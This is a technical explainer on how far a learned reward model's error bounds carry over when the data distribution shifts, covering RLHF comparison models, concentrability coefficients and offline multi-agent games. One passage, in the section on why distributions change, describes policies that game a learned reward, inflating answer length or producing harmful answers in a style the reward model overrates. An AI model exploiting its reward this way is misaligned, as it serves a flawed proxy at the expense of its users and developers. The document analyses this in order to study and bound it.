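# Error guarantees for reward models learned from fixed data when the distribution changes

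## The learned reward and the two distributions it meets

An error guarantee for a reward model is a mathematical limit on how far a reward learned from data can be from the true reward. Statistical theory supplies such a limit when situations and actions occur as often as they did in the data. Reward models are rarely used only under those conditions, because people fit them to choose new behaviour, which changes how often each situation and action occurs. Offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn decisions from records alone, has produced theorems on when a limit for one distribution yields a limit for another, and how much looser the second limit is.

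### A reward, a policy and a fixed dataset

A reward function assigns a number to each pair of a situation and an action. The situation, which papers call a state, context or prompt, may be a patient's symptoms or a question typed to a chatbot. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A learning algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

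In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot add to it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. The dataset contains real patients' treatment histories, the actions are the interventions that physicians chose, and no clinic would let a partly trained policy treat people to gather more data. The policy that generated the data, here the physicians' way of choosing treatments, is called the behaviour policy. It can be a mixture of several policies, as in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, where Tang, Chen and He (2026) treat the data used to learn a language model's reward as answers from several earlier policies, mixed in fixed proportions.

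Often nobody can write the reward function down, so it too has to come from data. A reward model is a function fitted to data that predicts the reward of a situation and an action. The usual notation is r* for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. The training error ε is the expected squared difference between them on the data distribution:

ε = E_data[(r̂ − r*)²]

A learner has only M samples from which to estimate ε. Estimating ε is even harder when the data are people's choices between two answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the choices do not reveal r* itself. Tang and colleagues therefore treat ε as a theoretical quantity.

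The expectation in ε is over the data distribution, which is the product of how often each situation came up and how often the behaviour policy took each action in it. The target distribution, on which r̂ is later used, has the same two parts, and either can change. The users of a released chatbot may ask different questions from those in the training set, and the chatbot may answer the same questions differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting difference in prediction quality the reward-model generalization gap.

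Ordinary testing does not reveal this gap. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that supervised learning relies on being able to estimate a classifier's error rate easily from examples held out from training. Because those examples come from the data distribution, they give a good estimate of ε but no direct estimate of the error on the target distribution.

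### Why the distribution changes

The distribution most obviously changes when someone wants to evaluate another policy. For example, a hospital has records made under one treatment rule and asks how a different rule would have fared. Jiang and Xie call this off-policy evaluation. Levine and colleagues describe such questions as counterfactual because the answer concerns actions that the physicians mostly did not take. If an episode has several steps, early actions also affect which situations arise later. Levine and colleagues illustrate this problem with a known result on imitation. Even if a policy is trained on the correct action for every recorded situation, the number of mistakes it makes can grow with the square of the episode's length. The number grows linearly if the learner can collect new labels in the situations its own policy reaches.

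Optimisation can also change the distribution. In RLHF, a developer first fits r̂ and then trains a policy to score highly on it, so this training determines the target distribution. Suppose that longer answers tended to win the comparisons in the data. The reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, which is reasonable on those data, but training then produces answers that are much longer than is useful. Lukas, summarising a paper for ICML 2025, uses the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has low training error but the policy that maximises it does badly under r*. His example is a chatbot whose developers reward refusals of dangerous requests. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space hardly ever occur in the training data, so a reward model can overrate that style while adding almost nothing to ε, and a policy that maximises r̂ may adopt it.

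Lukas presents this as a worst-case analysis and expects deep learning to do better in many settings. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case where it did. The experiment trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps against a learned reward and compared that reward with an answer key on all 25,600 answers in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy had found nothing to exploit. However, 100 steps on a small model is modest optimization pressure, and most uses of a reward model have no answer key. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises researchers to check a trained policy with independent tests as well as with the reward model that trained it.

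The distribution can also change when the agent under study behaves as before. If other agents in the environment change their policies, the combinations of actions that occur will differ from those in the data. *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2021) discusses cars or robots from different companies, each trained only on records of its own actions, collected while the others followed different policies.

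### Games, equilibria and the equilibrium gap

A game has N agents. Each picks an action, and each agent's reward may depend on the actions of all. A joint policy gives a probability to every combination of actions. If the agents randomise independently of one another, it is a product policy. Jiang and Lu use a game with two agents and two actions, here A and B, in which both agents receive the same reward:

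| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1 | 5 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 6 | 1 |

In the data, agent 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and agent 2 plays A with probability 0.4. Each agent's records show the rewards and its own actions, but not the other agent's actions. In agent 1's records, the average reward is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 for A and 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0 for B. In agent 2's records, it is 2.0 for A and 4.2 for B. If each agent chooses the action with the higher average, agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B, and they receive 5. They would receive 6, the highest reward, if agent 1 played B and agent 2 played A, but B looks worse in agent 1's records because agent 2 played A only 40 per cent of the time. A full log of both agents' actions would remove this confusion, but the best combination would still make up only 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, of the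 data.

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. "A and B" is one because the reward would fall from 5 to 1 if either agent switched alone. "B and A" is another, with a reward of 6.

A coarse correlated equilibrium does not require the agents to act independently. If a public coin toss decides between these two combinations, the agents' actions depend on each other and the expected reward is 5.5. An agent must commit to any deviation before the toss. Agent 1 would average 3 by always playing A and 3.5 by always playing B, so it has no reason to deviate, and the same arithmetic applies to agent 2. In *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2024) aim for coarse correlated equilibria because Nash equilibria can be hard to compute even in ordinary single-round games.

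The equilibrium gap measures how far a joint policy is from this condition. It is the most that any agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Write V_i(π) for agent i's expected reward under the joint policy π, and V_i(μ, π₋ᵢ) for its reward if it switches to the policy μ while the others go on as before. Then:

gap(π) = max over agents i and policies μ of [V_i(μ, π₋ᵢ) − V_i(π)]

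The behaviour policy in the example earns 3.32 on average. Agent 1 could raise this to 3.4 by always playing A, a gain of 0.08, and Agent 2 could raise it to 4.2 by always playing B, a gain of 0.88. The gap is the larger gain, 0.88. For the coin toss the formula gives a negative number, since every deviation lowers the average reward. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, count "no deviation" among the options, which makes the gap zero. A gap of zero does not guarantee a good outcome, since the equilibrium that yields 5 instead of 6 also has a gap of zero.

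Computing a gap from a learned reward r̂ requires r̂ to be accurate on the joint policy and on the combinations that would occur if one agent deviated from it. A single equilibrium therefore has several target distributions.

### The form of the guarantees

The theorems on this subject share one shape:

error on the target ≤ (coverage factor) × (training error)

Coverage refers to conditions under which the data contain enough of what the target distribution visits, and the coverage factor measures it. In the simplest version, which Jiang and Xie state for functions in general, both errors are averages of squared differences, and the factor is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same point. Tang and colleagues instead bound the difference between a policy's value under r̂ and under r*. That difference is an average of unsquared errors, so their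 bound contains √ε instead of ε.

The inequality holds for any r̂, but it is useful when ε is small. To show that ε is small, the theory needs realizability, the assumption that r* belongs to the class of functions from which the learner picks r̂. Zhan and colleagues assume it for every agent's reward at every time step, and *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) assumes it for each agent's reward in an offline game.

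Realizability fails in the 2×2 game if the learner fits the common reward with functions of agent 1's action alone, because the true reward depends on both actions. The best such function predicts 3.4 for A and 3.0 for B, and its expected squared error on the data is about 4.27. More samples cannot reduce this error. A larger function class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it needs more data to search.

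Jiang and Xie warn that in reinforcement learning, realizability is often not enough to learn value functions, which predict the reward of a whole future course of action. Some standard methods learn these functions by fitting each new estimate to targets computed from the last one, and this process can diverge even with unlimited data. Fitting a model of single-step reward to observed rewards is ordinary regression and does not have this problem.

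### A running example with binary actions

We can compare the bounds numerically with a small example. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1, there is only one situation, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the data, each agent independently plays 1 with probability 1/C, for some C > 1. In the target distribution, all agents play 1. That combination has probability 1/Cᴺ in the data, so the coverage factor can grow exponentially with N.

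Take N = 1 and C = 2, so that half of the data show action 0 and half action 1. Let the true rewards be r*(0) = 0.5 and r*(1) = 0.4, and let the learned ones be r̂(0) = 0.5 and r̂(1) = 0.6. The reward model is exact on action 0 and off by 0.2 on action 1, and the two errors compare as follows:

- training error: ½ × 0² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.02
- squared error on the target: 0.2² = 0.04

The error on the target is twice the training error, the most that a coverage factor of C = 2 allows. The training error is lower because r̂ is accurate on half of the training data. The example also shows how optimising r̂ leads a policy to such mistakes. Action 0 is truly better, but r̂ ranks action 1 first, so a policy that maximises r̂ always plays action 1 and produces exactly this target distribution.

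A training error of 0.02 does not by itself show where the error lies. If all of it were on action 0, the error on the target would be zero. The guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which all of the error is on action 1, and the possible error on the target grows as action 1 becomes rarer in the training data. With C = 10, the same training error is compatible with a squared error of 0.2 on action 1, so the prediction could be off by about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

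If action 1 never occurs in the data, r̂(1) can take any value without affecting ε, so no finite factor exists. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for three agents. They construct two games that generate identical logs because agent 1 never plays action 1 in either. If agent 1 switched to action 1, its expected payoff would be 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other. However long the log is, any method that uses only the log to tell the games apart will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

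## What the data guarantee on their own distribution

A guarantee for the target distribution must start from an upper bound on the training error ε. Statistical theory gives a bound that depends on the number of samples M, the size of the function class, and whether the data contain numerical scores or only choices between two answers.

### Learning from numerical scores

Suppose that each record contains a situation, an action and a score y between 0 and 1. The scores are noisy, but their average for a given situation and action is r*. The learner has a finite class R of candidate functions, also with values between 0 and 1, and picks the one with the smallest average squared difference from the scores. If R contains r* and the records are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

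ε ≤ 11 × log(|R|/δ) / M

Here |R| is the number of candidates and the logarithm is natural. The analyst sets δ, the chance of drawing a dataset so unrepresentative that the limit fails.

The proof compares each candidate r with r* on the same records. On one record, the excess loss of r is

Z = (r − y)² − (r* − y)²

The noise in y averages out, so the expected value of Z is E[(r − r*)²], which is the error of r. r̂ has the smallest average loss in the records, and r* was also a candidate, so the average Z of r̂ in the records is zero or less. The error of r̂ can therefore be large only if chance made its average Z much lower than expected. Bernstein's inequality limits how far an average differs from its expectation when the variance is small. The variance of Z is at most four times the error of r, so for candidates close to r*, the average Z is unlikely to be far from its expectation. Allowing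 each candidate a failure probability of δ/|R| produces the logarithm, and solving for the error of r̂ gives the limit.

In the running example with one agent, suppose each candidate reward function assigns each of the two actions a reward of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which gives 11² = 121 functions. To guarantee an ε of at most 0.02 with 95 per cent probability, the formula requires about 4,300 samples. With steps of 0.01 there are 10,201 functions, 84 times as many, but the formula requires only about 6,700 samples.

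Both numbers are far too conservative for such a simple problem. Averaging the scores of each action separately would bring the expected error down to 0.02 with about 25 samples. The formula must hold for every class of 121 functions and every kind of bounded noise, so its rate is more useful than its constant. Ten times as many samples divide the limit by ten.

A reward model with real-valued parameters belongs to an infinite class, so |R| is infinite and can't be used in the error limit. Many functions in the class are nearly identical, so the theory counts groups of similar functions instead. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) does this with bracketing numbers. A bracket is a pair of functions that lie close together, one above the other. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets needed for every function in the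 class to lie inside at least one. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the logarithm of this number is proportional to d, apart from a slowly growing factor, and the error limit shrinks roughly as d/M.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs, and therefore how easily the class can fit noise. The resulting theorem bounds the gap between the average loss on the data and the expected loss for all functions in the class at once. It does not require realizability, but the bound includes a term that shrinks only as 1/√M, where M is the number of samples, so reducing that term tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

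### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Language-model developers usually have rankings instead of scores. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the procedure used for InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI. Existing models generate several answers to each prompt, a person ranks them, and the developer fits a reward model to the rankings.

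To connect choices with rewards, the theory needs a model of how people choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers action a to action b in situation s is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r*(s,a) − r*(s,b)]))

This is the logistic curve, which gives a probability of one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows. In the running example, r*(0) = 0.5 and r*(1) = 0.4, so people choose action 0 in 52.5 per cent of comparisons. Because this margin is so small, it takes about 1,100 comparisons for the majority to favour the better action with 95 per cent probability.

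Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 would also give 52.5 per cent, and the amount added could vary from one situation to the next. Comparisons therefore cannot limit ε itself, however many there are. They can limit the error in reward differences:

ε_pair = E_data[([r̂(s,a) − r̂(s,b)] − [r*(s,a) − r*(s,b)])²]

In the example, the learned reward rates action 1 higher than action 0 by 0.1, when it should rate it lower by 0.1. The difference is off by 0.2, so if every comparison sets one action against the other, ε_pair is 0.2² = 0.04. The missing constant affects estimates of how much reward a policy collects, though not which action is best in a situation, so Zhan, Uehara and colleagues always measure a policy's reward relative to that of a reference policy.

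The standard way to fit r̂ is maximum likelihood, which selects the function that gives the recorded choices the highest probability. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues bound its error in two steps. They first show that the predicted choice probabilities are accurate on the data distribution, with an expected squared error of order log(𝒩/δ)/M, where 𝒩 is the bracketing number. They then convert errors in probability into errors in reward, which costs a factor κ:

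ε_pair ≤ c × κ² × log(𝒩/δ) / M

Here c is a fixed constant. The bound also holds for every function in the class whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum, so the method yields a set of plausible rewards as well as a single estimate.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a related result for comparisons that arrive one at a time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors in reward differences on the comparisons seen so far add up to at most 2e × log(N_R × T/δ) in all T rounds, where N_R measures the size of the class. Since this total grows only logarithmically, the average squared error again falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons.

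### Why a wide reward range is expensive

The factor κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. The curve is steep near zero, where raising the difference from 0 to 1 moves the choice probability from 50 to 73 per cent. Raising it from 5 to 6 moves the probability only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent. Detecting that smaller change takes a great many comparisons, even though the reward difference grows by the same amount.

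At a difference of x the slope is 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), so κ = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ at the largest possible difference. The required number of comparisons grows with κ²:

| Largest reward difference | Chance that the better answer wins | κ | Comparisons needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22.1 | 19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 875 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 19 million |

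The bound treats every comparison as if it fell on the flattest part of the curve. If most of the recorded comparisons are between answers of similar quality, the actual error may be far smaller. But *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that in language-model applications one answer often beats another almost every time, which under Bradley–Terry implies a large reward range and makes the bounds useless. The exponential factor is even larger when people compare whole sequences of actions, because the rewards of all the steps add up. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this factor was unavoidable. The paper presents an algorithm that avoids it, but the algorithm chooses which comparisons to collect next, which a learner with a fixed dataset cannot do.

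### Linear rewards and the data covariance

For linear rewards, the bound can be stated in terms of the parameters. Zhu and colleagues assume r*(s,a) = θ* · φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a known list of d features and θ* contains their unknown weights. In a language model, φ can be the output of the network with its last layer removed. The analysis keeps φ fixed, but InstructGPT's developers could also train the layers that compute it.

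Let x be the difference between the features of the two answers in a comparison. The data covariance Σ is the average of x xᵀ over all M comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ c × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²M) + λB² )

The norm on the left weights the parameter error by the data. With λ = 0, its square is the average squared error in reward differences over the recorded comparisons, so the bound restates the earlier guarantee with d in place of the logarithm of the class size. B is an upper limit on the length of θ*, and λ is a small number that keeps the expression well behaved when the comparisons do not cover every direction.

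The factor γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve, so 1/γ serves as κ. If φ has length at most L, each reward lies between −LB and LB, and two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. But Zhu and colleagues print LB in the exponent of this result, and 2LB in a later theorem. The larger exponent is the safe choice. It also agrees with the restatement by Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, in which the number of comparisons grows as exp(4LB).

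The weighted error can be small even when a single weight is far off. Suppose 99 per cent of the comparisons are between answers differing by one unit of length and 1 per cent between answers differing by one unit of correctness. If the weighted squared norm of the parameter error is 0.01, the weight on length is off by at most about 0.1, but the weight on correctness could be off by 1. This hardly matters on the data distribution, because correctness rarely decides a comparison there.

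The same rate holds if a developer splits each ranking into pairs and treats them as separate comparisons, as the InstructGPT developers did. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the probability of the whole ranking instead gives estimates with smaller variance when the dataset is large.

### A bound that uses the learned parameters

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the earlier bounds for models that are not linear in their parameters, such as neural networks, cannot be computed. Some require knowing the complexity of the function class, which is unknown for many networks. Computing the coverage coefficient of Zhan, Uehara and colleagues requires knowing the true reward and taking a maximum over the whole class. Zhu and colleagues' extension to nonlinear rewards contains a term that depends on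 the curvature of the reward function and stays above zero even with unlimited data.

Chen and colleagues also object that the λB² term in the linear bound does not shrink. This objection is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues let λ fall as M grows. They also allow λ = 0 when Σ is invertible, which is the case Chen and colleagues study.

Their alternative replaces the features with gradients. For a small change in the parameters, the gradient of a reward difference shows how much that difference changes, so it does the work of x in the linear model. Chen and colleagues compute the gradients at the learned parameters θ̂ and average their products into a matrix Σ(θ̂), whose smallest eigenvalue is α̂. This number is small if some combination of parameters barely affects the recorded comparisons. In the linear case with λ = 0, their bound is

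‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ(θ̂)} ≤ (b / (ζ√α̂)) × √( 8d × log(2d/δ) / M )

where b limits the length of the reward's gradient and ζ is again the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The exponential cost of a wide reward range therefore remains.

The assumptions are demanding. The true parameters must lie in the set that the learner searches, and the reward and its first three derivatives must be bounded. In the nonlinear case, the parameters must also stay within a radius that shrinks as d grows, and M must exceed a threshold for which the theorem gives no formula. Above all, α̂ must be positive, which requires at least as many comparisons as parameters because each comparison adds only one direction to Σ(θ̂). Reward models built on large language models don't meet this condition, since they have billions of parameters and far fewer comparisons.

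Even where the bound applies, it can be too large to be useful. The eigenvalue α̂ cannot exceed 4b²/d, and ζ cannot exceed ¼, so the bound is at least 2d × √(8 × log(2d/δ)/M). For a model with 84 parameters and 150 comparisons, the sizes in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, this minimum is about 110 at δ = 0.05. Reducing it to 0.1 would take at least 180 million comparisons.

The experiment suggests that α̂ is better used to guide data collection. Chen and colleagues trained a reward model for a simulated running robot on 100 comparisons, and it predicted 73.4 per cent of 10,000 preferences correctly. Adding fifty samples chosen at random raised the accuracy to 77.4 per cent, while adding fifty chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4 per cent. These are single figures from one small task. With a fixed dataset, a developer can still use α̂ to detect thin data, although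 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that computing it for a large network is an open problem.

### When realizability or the choice model fails

If the class R does not contain r*, let ε₀ be the error of the best function in the class. The argument for numerical scores then gives

ε ≤ 2ε₀ + c × log(|R|/δ) / M

and only the second term shrinks as M grows.

The best function in the class also depends on who generated the data. In the 2×2 game, the best function of agent 1's action alone ranked A above B. Had agent 2 played A 80 per cent of the time instead of 40, the best function would have predicted 1.8 for A and 5.0 for B, reversing the ranking. Under realizability, by contrast, r* is the best function on every distribution.

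Learning from comparisons can also fail because people may not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, even if nobody has corrupted the labels. Suppose that 70 per cent of labellers value answer a above answer b by 4 units, and the other 30 per cent value b above a by 4. Labellers then choose a in 69 per cent of comparisons, and maximum likelihood infers a difference of 0.8, which describes neither group. The model fits these choices perfectly, so the data contain no sign of the error.

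Other patterns of preference fit no reward. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 90 per cent of the time, and each pair is equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. It predicts 50 per cent for every pair, so it is off by 40 percentage points however much data there are. In general, maximum likelihood converges to the reward whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. The bound on ε_pair no longer applies, because there may be no r* to measure the error against.

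Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, propose a method that doesn't use a choice model. It treats each comparison as a linear constraint on the reward and returns the set of rewards that satisfy the constraints. Their guarantee covers how well such a reward agrees with people's choices on new pairs from the same distribution. This is weaker than a guarantee that the reward is close to r*, because without a choice model, a preference for a over b doesn't show how much better a was.

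## Concentrability: carrying an error bound to another distribution

The bounds on ε hold only for the data distribution. A coverage factor called a concentrability coefficient extends them to a target distribution. Several such coefficients are in use, and they differ in how strong their requirements on the data are and in which kind of error they bound.

### Three ways to measure the mismatch

Write e(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − r*(s,a) for the error of the learned reward, and

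w(s,a) = P_target(s,a) / P_data(s,a)

for the density ratio. A ratio of 5 means that the target visits a situation and action five times as often as the data do. If the data miss something that the target visits, w is infinite there. Otherwise w has an average of 1 on the data, and multiplying by w turns an average over the data into an average over the target. This step is called a change of measure.

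The most demanding coefficient is the largest density ratio, C_max = max w(s,a). The transfer takes one line:

E_target[e²] = E_data[w × e²] ≤ C_max × E_data[e²] = C_max × ε

A less demanding coefficient is the mean squared density ratio, C₂ = E_data[w²]. It equals 1 + χ², where χ² = E_data[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence. It also equals E_target[w], the average ratio that the target policy meets. The transfer uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the mean squares:

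|E_target[e]| = |E_data[w × e]| ≤ √(E_data[w²] × E_data[e²]) = √(C₂ × ε)

The left-hand side is the size of the error in r̂'s estimate of the target policy's average reward. Xie and Jiang (2020) use this argument in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* and also show that C₂ never exceeds C_max, because E_data[w²] ≤ C_max × E_data[w] = C_max. However, the error bounded using C₂ is less informative, because positive and negative errors can cancel in an average. For rewards between 0 and 1, Cauchy–Schwarz also bounds the mean squared error on the target, but only by √(C₂ × ε), which approaches zero more slowly than ε.

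Both coefficients allow for errors of any shape. Under realizability, however, e is the difference between two functions in the class R, and many shapes may be impossible. A class-relative coefficient takes the worst ratio of target error to training error among the functions that the learner could pick:

C_sq(R) = max over r in R of E_target[(r − r*)²] / E_data[(r − r*)²]

C_avg(R) = max over r in R of (E_target[r − r*])² / E_data[(r − r*)²]

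The maximum excludes r*. Because r̂ belongs to R, its ratio is at most the maximum, so E_target[e²] ≤ C_sq(R) × ε and |E_target[e]| ≤ √(C_avg(R) × ε). *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) uses a ratio of mean squares for value functions, which reduces to C_sq(R) when there is only one step.

The two transfer proofs hold for every function in R, so C_sq(R) ≤ C_max and C_avg(R) ≤ C₂. If R contains every function, both become equalities, because an error confined to where w is largest attains C_max and an error proportional to w attains C₂. A finite C_max is therefore the strongest assumption, a finite C₂ is weaker, and a finite C_avg(R) is weaker still. C_sq(R) can be larger or smaller than C₂.

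The same proofs work for comparisons. The two distributions then describe pairs of answers, and e is the error in the reward difference.

### The coefficients on one example

In the running example with one agent and C = 1,000, the behaviour policy plays action 1 with probability 0.001. If the target policy plays it with probability 0.1, the density ratio is 0.1/0.001 = 100 for action 1 and 0.9/0.999 ≈ 0.90 for action 0, so C_max = 100 and C₂ = 0.001 × 100² + 0.999 × 0.90² ≈ 10.8.

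Now suppose the developer knows that action 1 is worth exactly 0.1 less than action 0, and has to learn only the overall level. Every function in this class is off by the same amount on both actions, so its error is the same on every distribution, and both class-relative coefficients are 1. With a training error of 0.0001, the limits on the average error are:

| Coefficient | Value | Limit on the average error on the target |
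|---|---|---|
| C_max | 100 | 0.100 |
| C₂ | 10.8 | 0.033 |
| C_avg(R), difference known | 1 | 0.010 |

If nothing is known about the rewards, the bounds from the first two coefficients are tight or nearly tight. When all of the training error lies on action 1, r̂(1) is off by 0.316. The mean squared error on the target is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which equals C_max × ε, and the average error is 0.032, just under the limit from C₂. If the target policy always played action 1, both coefficients would be 1,000, because there would be only one density ratio to average.

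A larger coefficient means more data is needed. With C_max = 100, guaranteeing a mean squared error of 0.02 on the target requires an ε of 0.0002, so the class of 121 functions needs about 430,000 samples instead of the 4,300 calculated earlier.

Knowledge of the reward can even make up for missing data. If action 1 never occurred in the records, C_max and C₂ would be infinite, but the class-relative coefficient would still be 1 for the developer who knows the difference between the actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) gives a similar example with three actions worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The data never contain the best action, so its density ratio is infinite. But the learner has only two candidate functions, and the paper's coverage condition, which is relative to those candidates, holds exactly.

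The class-relative ratio is sensitive to small changes in the class, though. Suppose the developer knows the difference between the two rewards only to within 0.001. The class then contains a function that is right about action 0 and off by 0.001 on action 1. Its ratio of mean squared errors is 100, the same as for an unrestricted class. But the mean squared error on the target is still at most 1.11 × ε + 0.0000002, so the true risk has barely changed. In such cases a bound with a small added term is far more informative than a single ratio.

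### From dynamic programming to offline learning

Concentrability comes from approximate dynamic programming, which computes value functions for problems too large to solve exactly. Fitted value iteration, one of its methods, samples situations in each round and fits a new function to targets computed from the previous one. Older bounds, such as one from 1994 that Xie and Jiang quote, used the largest error over all situations and actions, but regression controls only the average error on the sampled distribution.

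Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit a 2003 paper by Rémi Munos with the coefficient that closed this gap. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, then gave bounds for a finite number of samples. An error made m rounds before the end affects situations that a policy reaches about m steps later, so their analysis compares the distribution after m steps with the sampling distribution, for every m, and averages the results with less weight on distant steps. This discounting keeps the average finite for a reasonably large class of systems (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026).

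Chen and Jiang simplified the condition to a single number C, which must bound the density ratio for every distribution that any policy can produce at any step. The number of samples in their theorem is proportional to C. A year later, Xie and Jiang compared the data with everything a policy visits over time, rather than with what it visits at each step. They illustrate the difference with a long chain of situations and only one possible action. Only one policy exists and the data come from it, so there is no shift, and C_max and C₂ are both 1. At any single step, however, the agent is certain to be in one particular situation, while the data are spread along the whole chain. Every step-by-step coefficient is therefore at least 1/(1 − γ). Here γ is the factor by which each step of delay discounts a reward, so these coefficients are at least 100 when γ = 0.99.

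Theorists also have to choose which policies the coefficient must cover. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) writes C_π for the largest density ratio of a policy π and defines uniform concentrability as the maximum of C_π over all policies. In the running example with C = 1,000, always playing action 0 has C_π = 1.001 and always playing action 1 has C_π = 1,000. Action 0 is better, so the uniform coefficient is 1,000 only because it must also cover the worse policy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) makes this objection to uniform concentrability with a similar two-action example. Much later work assumes only that the data cover a single policy, usually the best one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the data are essentially expert demonstrations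 when this single-policy coefficient is close to 1.

Researchers still rely on conditions of this type. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) uses a constant C_B that limits how much one transition can magnify an error. After k rounds, the influence of the initial guess is of order (γ × C_B)ᵏ. This shrinks to zero as k grows only if C_B is below 1/γ, which is about 1.11 for γ = 0.9.

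Statisticians call the one-step problem covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs does not. Here the inputs are situations and actions, and the unchanged relation is r*. If the people who judge the answers come to value different things, r* changes too, and none of these coefficients accounts for the resulting error.

The usual correction for covariate shift multiplies the loss on each record by w, so that the average over the data estimates the loss on the target. Another approach, distributionally robust learning, minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions close to the training distribution. If the set contains every distribution with a chi-squared divergence of at most ρ, Cauchy–Schwarz limits the damage:

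E_target[loss] ≤ E_data[loss] + √(ρ × Var_data(loss))

Panaganti and colleagues apply this approach to offline reinforcement learning. Their sets contain models of how one state leads to the next, and their guarantee needs only single-policy coverage.

### Two rewards that the data cannot separate

If the class is unrestricted, no algorithm can do without coverage. Suppose the data never contain action 1, and the target policy always plays it. Consider two possible true rewards that agree on action 0, one with r*(1) = 0 and the other with r*(1) = 1. Both generate the same records with the same probabilities, so the learner must produce the same r̂(1) in both cases, or draw it from the same distribution. Any value is at least 0.5 away from one of the two true values, so in at least one case the expected squared error on the target is at least 0.25. This holds for every M. Wang, Cao and Tang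 apply the same argument to the gain from a deviation in three-agent games.

The argument also gives a lower bound on the error when coverage is thin. If action 1 has probability 1/1,000 in the data, a dataset of 1,000 records contains no example of it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. In those datasets the learner is again guessing, so for one of the two rewards the expected squared error on the target is at least 0.37 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09. To make such datasets rare, M must be several times the coefficient. The proportional growth in Chen and Jiang's theorem is therefore due to the difficulty of the problem, not a weakness in their proof.

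Chen and Jiang regard the example with missing data as trivial, because the data were badly chosen. They prove a harder result in which the learner may choose the data distribution. With two actions and 20 steps, a decision tree has 2²⁰, or about a million, end points. Each gives a reward of 1 with probability one half, except one that gives it slightly more often. The class contains one reward function for each position of the better end point. The logarithm of its size is only about 14, so by ordinary theory a modest number of samples is enough for a small training error. But however the data are spread, some end point receives at most a millionth of them, and a policy can go there every time. Finding the better end point takes a number of samples proportional to the number of end points, even if the learner explores actively.

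The class-relative coefficient hardly helps here. A wrong candidate differs from r* at two end points, its own and the true one. If the data are spread evenly over the end points and the target policy always goes to one of those two, the ratio is 2¹⁹, half of C_max. Even a small class can contain candidates whose errors occur only where data are rare.

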